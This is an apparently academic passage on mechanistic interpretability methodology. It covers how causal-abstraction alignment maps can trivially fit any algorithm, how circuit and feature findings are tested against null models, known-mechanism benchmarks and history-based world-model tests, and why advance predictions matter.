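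A rotation is one kind of one-to-one recoding, and other kinds can change a network's description much more. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) give an example in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. The task is to look at two pairs of objects and answer yes if both pairs match or if neither does. One algorithm compares the objects within each pair, then compares the two results. A second algorithm compares the first pair and computes the final answer directly from all four objects, without storing whether the second pair matches. But the second pair matches exactly when the first comparison and the final answer agree, so a one-to-one recoding can replace the final answer with "second pair matches", turning the second algorithm into the first. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that many people would call these different algorithms.

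### Why an unrestricted map can fit any algorithm

Denis Sutter and colleagues examined what happens if an alignment map can be any one-to-one recoding of each layer. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, they prove that any algorithm for a task is then a perfect abstraction of any network that performs the task, under these assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
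- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- From every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's variables, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer on every input.

The result covers the kind of interventions researchers use, in which the values come from running the network on real inputs, possibly with earlier swaps. Sutter and colleagues also prove that a randomly initialized transformer with unlimited numerical precision almost surely keeps different inputs distinct. The assumptions can fail in other networks, for example if a layer discards information or the network cannot produce some outputs.

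The proof is easier to follow with a network for XOR. Two algorithms for this task use a variable P in different ways:

- Algorithm F sets P to the first bit, and answers 1 if P differs from the second bit.
- Algorithm B sets P to 1 if both bits are 1, and answers 1 if at least one bit is 1 and P is 0.

The inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 can be numbered 1 to 4. Because they produce four different activation vectors, a map can recode each vector as its input's number repeated, so the vector for 00 becomes (1,1). The first coordinate stands for P and the second for everything else. The first coordinate identifies the input, so it is enough to look up either algorithm's P.

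Copying P from the source input 11 into the base input 00 gives (4,1), a pair that no input produces. The map must convert this pair back to an activation vector before the network can continue, and any vector not already in use will do. Algorithm F predicts an output of 1 because P is 1 and the second bit is 0, while algorithm B predicts 0 because P is 1. A researcher who favors F can map (4,1) to a vector that makes the network output 1, and one who favors B can map it to a vector that makes the network output 0. If each does this for all 12 mixed pairs, both algorithms reach an IIA of 100% on the same network.

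The network only keeps the inputs distinct and makes each output reachable. The map contains the algorithm's output for every swap. The general proof repeats this construction layer by layer. A single real number can label countably many inputs, and so many activations lead to each output that some are always unused.

This is close to Chalmers's argument about input records, with the distinct activations as the record. Requiring separate parts does not prevent this, because each of the map's coordinates can depend on the whole layer, which is the freedom Chalmers warned against. The network can also hold all the recorded information, because the theorem uses real numbers with unlimited digits. A 32-bit number has only about four billion values, which is enough to label the inputs in an experiment but not every possible text.

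### High scores in untrained networks

The theorem shows that suitable maps exist, but not that training can find them. To test whether it can, Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network, which can learn complicated one-to-one recodings. They first used the two-pair task, hierarchical equality, with each object given as a list of four numbers. Their small networks were over 99% accurate.

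With linear maps, IIA for the algorithm with two comparisons fell substantially in the third layer, but with nonlinear maps it was close to perfect in every layer. From the linear result alone, researchers could conclude that the network no longer held the two comparisons in the third layer. In networks with random weights, the most complex maps reached over 80% IIA in the best of five runs. The exception was an algorithm that stores a copy of the first object, for which IIA stayed around 50% with every type of map. Further experiments suggested that the information was present but the reversible network was too small to use it.

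The other main task was indirect object identification, the name-completion task from the circuit studies. The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the larger models learned the task, but nonlinear maps reached perfect IIA in randomly initialized models of every size. In the largest model, which began to learn the task around training step 3,000, the result depended on the map's complexity.

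| Map | IIA over the course of training |
|---|---|
| Linear | close to perfect only in the fully trained model |
| Nonlinear, 1 or 2 layers | perfect only later in training |
| Nonlinear, 4 layers | high, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Nonlinear, 8 layers | near-perfect throughout, even before training |

So training did change the model, by making the variable accessible to simpler maps. A researcher who used only the eight-layer map would have missed this.

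These maps passed tests on swaps they had not seen in training. They predict the results of new interventions, unlike Putnam's labels, which fail as soon as conditions change. But in untrained models they still don't identify an algorithm that the model runs, so counterfactual tests alone do not prevent trivial matches when the map is unrestricted. The maps did fail a broader test, with low IIA on test sentences that shared no names with the training sentences.

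The theorem doesn't cover the random models, because they cannot do the task. They can still reach high IIA because the map can change the output during a swap. It cannot do so when the swapped inputs are identical, because any one-to-one map then returns the original activations and the model gives its untrained answer. Swaps between identical inputs therefore show when the map, rather than the model, is solving the task. A score near 100% on a model that fails the task should also raise the suspicion that the map is solving it.

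### Which maps to allow

The simplest restriction is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues find that this avoids the general triviality result, and linear IIA followed the Pythia model's own performance fairly closely. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may have learned part of the task. They can also miss real structure. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks that store a sequence by encoding each symbol in a vector's direction and the symbol's position in the vector's order of magnitude, which a linear map cannot separate. They knew of no variable that a pretrained large language model represents nonlinearly, but this is weak evidence that none exists, since researchers have mostly assumed linearity when searching.

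Another option is to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. The forum post *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* argues that a list of whole numbers could "implement" any program if step N of the program corresponds to the number N. Such a mapping is trivial because it only lists the steps of the computation. This suggests that a map should take less computation than the algorithm it is supposed to reveal. The rule works well for a primality test but poorly for the ABAB–ABBA variable, which is a single yes-or-no fact about word order that a small map can compute itself. Sutter and colleagues conclude that there is no principled way to decide how much added complexity a gain in accuracy justifies. Reporting the whole curve of accuracy against complexity, as in their Pythia results, at least avoids choosing one point on it.

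Researchers faced the same dilemma with probes, classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. A powerful probe may learn to compute the property instead of finding it there. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks, in which a probe of the same design learns random labels. If it does nearly as well as the original probe, the original's accuracy is poor evidence about the network. Sutter and colleagues report that Arora and colleagues have since applied this check to causal abstraction. The check measures how much a map can memorize, and the eight-layer maps could apparently memorize well. A map might pass the check and still compute a simple rule that the network does not use, because random labels contain no rule to learn.

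Many people first object to Putnam's construction on the ground that "r₁ or r₃" is not a natural state. Chalmers sets this objection aside because there seems to be no objective line between natural and unnatural states that would support it. Some technical conditions come close to drawing such a line. For example, Sun and Toneva use linear maps that cannot lengthen any vector and so cannot magnify a tiny difference in activations into a large one. The parity reading of the one-unit network would violate any limit of this kind.

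Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, start from fixed blocks of coordinates, each holding one concept, and ask which recodings preserve this arrangement. In their example, a network has two binary variables, x₁ and x₂, and a recoding replaces x₁ with y₁ = x₁ XOR x₂ while keeping y₂ = x₂. Setting x₁ to 0 now means copying the current value of y₂ into y₁, instead of setting y₁ to a constant. The recoded model makes the same predictions, but the concept that was in x₁ now depends on both y₁ and y₂.

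Zaghw and colleagues prove that only recodings within blocks, followed by a reordering of the coordinates, are guaranteed to preserve every abstraction built on those blocks. This is a precise reason to reject maps that mix blocks, though such a map may still preserve a particular abstraction. But the researcher must choose the blocks, and the theorem allows any one-to-one recoding inside a block, however complicated. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) also recommends separate groups of variables as a partial remedy for contrived maps, along with interventions on several variables at once and penalties for maps that ignore real causal influences.

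### Swaps that use an idle pathway

Even a rotation can mislead, because a swap may work through a dormant pathway, as Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues objected in 2023. Suppose a network receives a number x and has three units with activations x, 0 and x. Its output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it always outputs x. The first unit does not affect the output, and the second is dormant because it is always 0.

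With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, DAS could rotate the first two units by 45 degrees and copy the coordinate proportional to their sum. The sum becomes 5 while the difference stays at 1, so the units become 3 and 2. The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if this coordinate held the value of x that the network uses. But in ordinary runs the output comes entirely from the third unit. Copying either of the first two units alone doesn't change the output, and the second unit's value of 2 never occurs without an intervention.

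Makelov and colleagues called such results an "interpretability illusion". Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that the illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating the method. They also argued, as Sutter and colleagues report, that whether something counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causality. The example supports part of each position. The rotated coordinate controls the output, so it is useful for steering the network, but it is the wrong explanation of how the network computes its output when nobody intervenes.

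With both idle pathways and unrestricted maps, the researcher gets the predicted output by putting the network into a state that no input produces. The network's ordinary behavior does not constrain what the researcher can arrange in such a state.

A narrow set of inputs can also hide a false match. The forum post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* considers a model with two inputs that are always equal in the tests, so only 00 and 11 occur. An algorithm's single input can then correspond to either one, and the abstraction passes the tests regardless of which one the model uses. The post concludes that the formal definition does not correctly capture the model's computation. The map here is already as simple as possible, so limiting its complexity would not help.

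### Implementation without explanation

Geiger and colleagues accept that the theorem is a stronger version of Putnam's argument, but they keep causal abstraction. They define implementation relative to a class of allowed maps and are willing to leave that class unrestricted, in which case every suitable network implements every algorithm for its task. They compare this result with other theorems in which successful behavior implies internal structure, and they treat Sutter's proof as a method for controlling the network through the algorithm's variables.

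The claim about control seems overstated. In the XOR example, setting P produces the predicted output only because the map's designer worked out the prediction and chose an activation to match. Someone who can do that could get just as much control by overwriting the output directly. Geiger and colleagues also suggest that the required maps are hard to find in practice, since Sutter's reversible networks could not learn them. The networks did fail on the algorithm that copies the first object, but maps of the same type succeeded with the comparison algorithms and in untrained language models.

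Geiger and colleagues' main defense is that implementing an algorithm is not enough to explain behavior. Researchers usually want to predict what a network will do with new inputs or after further training, rather than explain a fixed list of inputs and outputs, and a contrived map is little help with that. If a child solves the task with pairs of shapes and faces by comparing the two items in each pair, we can expect the child to manage pairs of arrows too. They cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how models handled changed versions of a task, such as one with prices in a different currency.

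This standard is more promising because a map can fail it. The nonlinear maps that broke down on unfamiliar names failed it, regardless of their scores on familiar ones. Under this standard, a claim about an algorithm must also include the range of inputs on which it should hold.

Li and colleagues, who include Geiger and Icard, use such ranges to diagnose imperfect maps. They trained GPT-2 Small to judge the truth of statements of the form "(p and q) or r". DAS found a place in the middle of the network that seemed to represent the final answer, with an IIA of about 78%. When they sorted the inputs by which swaps succeeded, most of the well-explained ones had "p and q" false. In those cases the answer is r, so a feature that tracks only r looks like the answer. If p, q and r are each true half the time, swapping such a feature between random inputs would give an IIA of about 81%, close to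 the observed score.

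## Tests that separate structure from artifact

In the example above, a feature that tracked only r looked like the answer to "(p and q) or r" because the two agree on most inputs. Inputs with p and q true and r false would have separated them. Testing for the artifacts in earlier sections also requires finding a case where the real structure and a rival explanation lead to different results. Four rival explanations recur. The structure may come from how someone divided the activation space, from the architecture or the data, or from the alignment map, or the test inputs may have missed the cases where the description fails.

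### Swapping states that should be the same

If a macrostate is a genuine state of the network, it shouldn't matter which of its microstates the network is in. A state swap tests this by running the network on a string, replacing the resulting microstate with another from the same macrostate, and feeding in further symbols. Every output should match that of the unaltered run, including the output before any further symbol arrives.

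The one-unit network moves from s to 0.5s + 0.5x and accepts if s is at least 0.5. With q = 2, the upper cell contains 0.5, reached by the string 1, and 0.875, reached by 111. The network accepts in both states. After any further input, its output depends only on the last symbol, so swapping these microstates never changes the output. The same reasoning covers every pair in either cell, at least in exact arithmetic. With q = 3, the middle cell contains both 0.5 and 0.375, which is reached by 110. Replacing 0.5 with 0.375 changes the output from accept to reject, so the cell fails the test.

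Averaging can hide this failure. Suppose a researcher draws equally many random pairs of strings from each of the three cells and tests each pair on all 15 continuations of up to three symbols, including the empty one. About half the pairs from the middle cell disagree, but only on the empty continuation, and pairs from the other cells never disagree. Average agreement is about 98.9%, although the counter misclassifies one in six long random strings. The score drops to 83% if a pair counts as a failure when it disagrees on any continuation. A partition into genuine states would score 100% under both rules.

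The continuations also have to be long enough. *Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting* (2025) proves that if any string distinguishes two states of an n-state automaton, then some string of at most n − 2 symbols does. If a network behaves like a five-state machine, continuations of up to three symbols are therefore enough to tell its states apart. But the bound depends on the number of states, which the researcher is trying to find out.

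A pass does not show that all the macrostates are necessary. The four cells at q = 4 pass, and so does the reading from the previous section that also tracks whether the number of 1s is odd, because microstates with the same last symbol always have the same future outputs. Swaps between different macrostates can identify the unnecessary distinctions in both cases. If a swap doesn't change the output for any continuation, the distinction between those macrostates makes no difference to the network's behavior. Blair and Pollack's refinement test avoids such distinctions by splitting a macrostate only where the network's behavior requires it, but they do not claim that it is efficient for networks with many units.

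In a transformer, the usual equivalent of a state swap is an interchange intervention on chosen components, and the choice of components is itself a cut. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) shows how this cut can produce false agreement. The study trained transformers to predict the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and compared circuits from an ordinary model with those from a model trained with 75% of its weights held at zero. The two models' lists of the ten top-scoring attention heads overlapped heavily when a fixed rule settled ties, but much less when ties were broken at random. For example, if the same 100 heads tie in both models, a rule that takes the first ten gives a perfect match, while random choice leaves about one head in common.

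Other evidence in the same study is harder to attribute to the cut, because tie-breaking alone would not predict it. Some components appeared in the circuits for proofs that combine several rules but not in the circuits for the single rules. Removing these components from the sparse model reduced its accuracy on combined proofs but mostly left its accuracy on single rules intact.

### Comparing with systems that lack the structure

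In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found brain regions that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses this episode to argue that researchers should test explanations of neural networks against explicit null models.

An untrained network is one such null model. The paper also suggests resetting a single block of layers, shuffling the labels or using a partly trained checkpoint, each of which tests a different alternative explanation. Resetting one block, for instance, shows whether the structure depends on what that block learned. Such tests can require few null networks. If a trained network scores higher than all of 20 random null networks, the p-value is 1/21, just under the conventional threshold of 0.05. This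 result shows that the null networks do not explain the score, but it doesn't show that the proposed explanation is correct.

For circuits, a natural null model is a random subnetwork. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, used this comparison along with three stricter tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half the inputs.
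- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the performance of the remaining network should be statistically unrelated to that of the full model.
- Minimality: the circuit should contain no connection that it could lose without a significant change in performance. For comparison, the researchers add random paths to the circuit and measure the effect of removing connections from those paths.

They applied the tests to six published circuits. Two came from Tracr, which compiles programs into transformer weights, so the correct circuits are known. The other four came from trained transformers. Two of these, the induction circuit for repeated text and the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, came up in earlier sections. The docstring circuit completes Python documentation, and the Greater-Than circuit completes phrases such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later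 year.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr: reverse a sequence | pass | pass | pass |
| Tracr: proportion of x's | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-Than | fail | fail | fail |

None of the four circuits from trained transformers passed the equivalence test, one passed independence and two passed minimality.

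All three tests start from the assumption that the circuit has the ideal property and reject it only if there is enough evidence against it, so a circuit can pass because the researcher used too few examples. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real defect. The equivalence test also ignores how much the circuit's scores differ from the model's. A circuit that scored five units higher than the model on half the inputs and five units lower on the rest would pass, while one that always scored 0.01 lower would fail.

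The comparison with random circuits was more favorable to the IOI and Greater-Than circuits. Both reproduced the model's performance significantly better than random circuits that were 90% of the model's size, so their success is unlikely to be due to chance. However, about 20% of the connections in the IOI circuit and 50% of those in the Greater-Than circuit could be removed without much loss of faithfulness.

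One result also casts doubt on removal as a measure. When the researchers removed components by replacing their activations with those from an altered prompt, removing the whole model did less damage on these two tasks than removing just the circuit. The anomaly disappeared when they set the activations to zero instead.

### Networks whose mechanism is known

An alignment map can match a network to an algorithm that the network does not run. If researchers already know which algorithm the network runs, they can check the map against it directly. They can check any method for finding circuits or features the same way.

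Tracr provides networks with known circuits, but most of their weights and activations are zero, so a method that works on them may fail on ordinary networks. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained 86 small transformers to contain known circuits while keeping their weights similar to those of ordinary networks. An existing training method swaps in corresponding values from another input, in both the transformer and the algorithm, and penalizes the transformer if the outputs differ. However, it swaps only the components that stand for the algorithm's variables.

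Gupta and colleagues found that transformers trained in this way could pass every such swap while components not assigned to any variable still affected the output. Suppose a network should compute 3x + 2, and its output is the sum of three units holding 3x, x and 2 − x. If the first unit is assigned to the algorithm's variable 3x, swapping in its value from another input always gives the predicted result, because the x's in the other two units cancel. But swapping the second unit alone changes the output, even though it represents no variable in the algorithm. Gupta and colleagues' stricter method also swaps the unassigned components and penalizes any change in the output. Measuring interchange intervention accuracy only on the assigned components misses these contributions.

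Even in these networks, the mechanism is known only in a limited sense. A component outside the circuit can still contribute a constant, and swapping its activations between inputs doesn't reveal this because the constant is the same for every input. Setting components outside the circuit to zero (zero ablation) removes any such constant, and doing so changed the outputs. Gupta and colleagues say this may mean that the circuits are not entirely true, though they also note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

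*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, reports how well several search methods recover one known IOI circuit. In the table below, recovery is the chance that a connection from the true circuit ranks above one from outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.5. The last column gives results for the same task in ordinary GPT-2, where the true circuit is unknown. It shows the average gap in performance between the circuit each method finds and the full model, across many circuit sizes, so 0 is best.

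| Method | Recovery of the known circuit | Gap from GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Attribution patching (one gradient step) | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching (several steps, on activations) | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 |

Exact patching measures the effect of giving one connection at a time activations from another prompt, and attribution patching uses gradients to estimate this effect. Exact patching had the smallest gap in GPT-2 but was worse than random at recovering the known circuit. Information flow routes, which select connections by similarity instead of testing their effects, had a large gap in GPT-2 but recovered the known circuit nearly as well as one-step attribution patching. A small gap is therefore weak evidence that a method has found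 the right connections. The recovery figures come from a single circuit, and *MIB* notes that exact patching used fewer examples because it is slow.

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits with higher faithfulness scores better reproduce the full model's answers on new prompts. They took circuits from InterpBench and from earlier studies of language models, and made alternatives of equal size by replacing some components with others. When they compared two alternatives under resampling, the worse one scored higher in 0.7% to 16.3% of pairs, depending on the task. Under zero ablation, this rate reached 70%. For circuits that automated methods had found in language models, the rate was between 13% and 24% under resampling.

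Zero ablation produced the most serious errors. On one InterpBench task, the score was wrong in 72% of comparisons between the known circuit and an altered one. In those cases, the two circuits' agreement with the model differed by 61 percentage points on average. A likely reason is that zero ablation removes the constants that Gupta and colleagues describe.

Geng and colleagues attribute such errors to the unfamiliar signals a circuit receives when the rest of the model is overwritten. Restoring some of the original signals reversed 96 of 100 errors they selected, which supports this explanation. However, they also overwrite signals when they compare circuits, so the circuit that scores better reproduces more answers but may not be closer to the mechanism.

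This kind of test requires artificial data for sparse autoencoders, because nobody knows the true features of a language model. On the data of Korznikov and colleagues, three of four autoencoder designs reconstructed their inputs well but recovered few of the true features. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) provide a larger dataset in which some features occur together or only when others are present. They found that the Matching Pursuit design improved reconstruction without learning the true features. Chanin then used the data to check the scores used to evaluate autoencoders trained on language models. When many dictionary entries were removed, the spurious correlation removal score tended to be higher for autoencoders that had recovered the features less well.

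A newer benchmark, *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), labels the roles of 163 components in 84 known circuits so that researchers can test whether an AI agent, given a circuit, explains each role correctly. Sun and Toneva built six models by hand and used Gupta and colleagues' technique to make 100 versions of each, so they knew the correct answers when testing whether two models share an algorithm.

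*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition based on MIB. Combining several methods and dropping components with unstable effects improved the search for circuits. Nonlinear methods improved the search for an algorithm's variables, but that gain is hard to interpret, because a flexible enough map can perform the computation itself instead of finding it in the network.

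The InterpBench models are all small, and each performs only one task, so a method that cannot recover their circuits is unlikely to recover circuits in a large language model. Success is weaker evidence, because the method may still fail on a model with thousands of overlapping tasks.

### Histories that lead to the same state

A description can also look right because the test inputs are too easy. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give an example based on Connect Four. Players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. A model that chooses columns at random uses no information about the board, but if the columns are 1,000 spaces high, its next move is legal in more than 99% of positions. While every column has plenty of room, only a long series of moves would show that the model does not distinguish between positions.

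Two tests apply the Myhill–Nerode theorem directly to a model's outputs, without extracting an automaton or looking at activations. They require a task whose true automaton is known. The compression test takes two histories that lead to the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two histories that lead to different states and finds the shortest continuations that are valid after only one of them. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model also treats as valid after only that history, and it is zero for the random Connect Four player.

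Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, using three kinds of route. For one kind, noisy shortest paths, they randomly changed the street lengths, as if traffic varied, and then found the shortest routes. To test the models on unusual inputs, they also forced detours by replacing some of a model's turns with random legal ones.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Location decoded from activations | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid routes with 10% detours |
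|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 3% | 10% | 0.00 | 0.00 | not tested |
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

The first two measures alone would suggest that all three trained models had learned the street map. The history tests separated the model trained on random walks from the other two, and the detours confirmed the difference. When half of all turns were detours, 97% of the random-walk model's routes were still valid, but neither shortest-path model produced a valid route.

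The random-walk model's compression score of 0.50 needs careful interpretation because the scoring is strict. A pair of histories scores zero if the model allows even one continuation after the first that it does not allow after the second. The main tests count a turn as allowed if its probability is above 1%, so a turn with a probability of 1.1% after the first history and 0.9% after the second is enough to fail the pair. The researchers also tried other thresholds.

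A map reconstructed from the transformer's routes contained impossible streets, which is further evidence that the transformer lacked a coherent map. The null model was a second map, reconstructed from correct routes with errors added at the same rate as the transformer's. This second map was much closer to the real one, so occasional mistakes don't explain the incoherence.

Vafa and colleagues found similar gaps in language models current in 2024. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle about seating three people, but its compression score was only 0.21, and the best of the eight models scored 0.53. These figures are weak evidence about current models, but they show that solving a puzzle and treating equivalent histories alike are different abilities.

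The tests compare a model with the true automaton, so they measure the model's accuracy rather than an extracted machine's fidelity to the model. To test fidelity, a researcher could group histories by the extracted machine's states and check whether the model treats histories in the same group alike. This method would not need a state vector, which transformers lack. It would still test only behavior, so it could not show where or how the transformer stores the state.

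### Predictions made in advance

A researcher who has already seen the results can usually find a description that fits them. After many published findings in psychology and the social sciences failed to replicate, researchers in those fields began to register their analyses before collecting data. A similar practice would suit extracted machines, because they make definite predictions about untested strings.

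In the one-unit network, for example, the two-state machine predicts that the network will reject the string of ten 1s followed by a 0, while the three-state counter predicts that it will accept it. The network rejects the string, which rules out the counter. An unfinished extraction can also yield such predictions. For Blair and Pollack's Tomita 2 network, the refinement never reached a final machine, but its early stages implied that the network rejects every string ending in 1 or in 110 and accepts any number of repetitions of 10.

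Very long inputs can expose a failure even when the description is correct in theory. In a one-unit network that uses 32-bit numbers, as neural networks often do, the activation rounds up to exactly 1 after 25 consecutive 1s. A 0 then halves it to 0.5, and the network accepts a string that the two-state machine rejects, because the network has no margin for noise around its threshold. The counter happens to predict this result correctly, so one successful prediction on an unusual input is weak evidence unless the alternatives have also been put through tests they could fail.

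Registering predictions does not help separate two descriptions that predict the same results. It also works only if the predictions are specific. "The model uses this feature to represent years" is hard to refute, but "copying this value from the second prompt will change the answer to 1984" would be easy to refute if it were false.

### The tests together

The table combines these tests with the ones from earlier sections.

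| Test | Rival that it can exclude | Known failure |
|---|---|---|
| State swap | The cut groups states that have different futures | Passes partitions with unnecessary states |
| Refinement until closed | The cut groups states that have different futures | Relies on rounding, and practical only for small networks |
| Random tie-breaking | A selection rule produces the overlap between circuits | Does not show that either circuit is right |
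| Untrained network | The architecture or the data produces the structure | Some scores are nearly the same for trained and untrained networks |
| Random circuits | Any subnetwork of that size would do as well | Passes circuits with many unnecessary connections |
| Agreement between seeds | The random starting point produces the structure | A method can force agreement, for example with fixed reference points |
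| Limits on the map | The map does the computation | Linear maps can miss real structure and can use idle pathways |
| Known mechanism | The method finds pieces that are not there | Covers only small, artificial cases |
| Equivalent and distinct histories | Short tests miss confusions between states | Needs a known automaton and a probability threshold |
| Predictions made in advance | Someone fitted the description to results already seen | Cannot separate descriptions that predict the same results |

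Blair and Pollack's four-state machine for Tomita 4 does well against this list. Refinement ended with a closed and output-pure partition. Any such partition passes every state swap, so a bad cut is unlikely, apart from rounding errors. The same procedure gave a far larger machine one training pass earlier. That checkpoint serves as a null model and shows that the method does not find four states in every network of this type. The tendency of untrained networks to sort strings by their endings is not enough to explain the result either, because no machine with a fixed-length memory recognizes Tomita 4.

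The map is also not a serious concern here, since the partition starts from the network's own boundary between accepting and rejecting. The main gap is replication, because Blair and Pollack trained only one network for each language, and this one became regular after a tiny change in its weights. Testing the machine's predictions on very long strings would show whether that small difference in weights matters in practice.

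The IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small has weaker support. It beats large random circuits, so its performance is unlikely to be due to chance. In Geng and colleagues' tests, it also gave the same answers as the full model 99% of the time on new prompts. It can still fail the equivalence test, because that test compares the exact scores, while the answer depends only on which name scores higher.

The boundaries of the circuit are less secure. The circuit failed the minimality test, its score varies with the ablation used, and automated searches have found other accurate circuits that share few connections with one another. A flexible map cannot establish what the parts compute, because such maps also "found" the order of the names in untrained models. The evidence supports the claim that these connections matter for the task and can reproduce most of the model's answers, but it does not establish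 that they are the whole mechanism or the only one.

### Whether excluding rivals is enough

No combination of these tests guarantees a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues found many explanations with perfect scores even in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Adding tests may rule out some explanations, but others differ only in ways that no available test detects. Choosing the simplest explanation does not always help, because two can be equally simple. For example, if two neurons are interchangeable, there is no reason to prefer an explanation that uses one over an explanation that uses the other.

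*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replies that researchers should say which alternatives a finding rules out and which it leaves open. If several explanations fit equally well, researchers should report all of them. Someone who believes a network runs one true algorithm can accept this too, because they still need evidence that singles it out.

This is a reasonable standard, and experiments normally work this way. Kolen's network with random weights showed that clusters can form without training, and later researchers could then check whether their own clusters did more than sort strings by their endings. Similarly, a single intervention would rule out at least one of the two readings of the XOR circuit. Neither step requires proving that one theory is uniquely correct or listing every possible explanation.

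However, the standard depends on someone thinking of the right rival explanations. Before Kolen ran an untrained network, matching clusters looked like good evidence of learning. The standard also gives researchers a reason to vary their tests more, because narrowing the set of tests can never reduce the number of explanations that fit perfectly.
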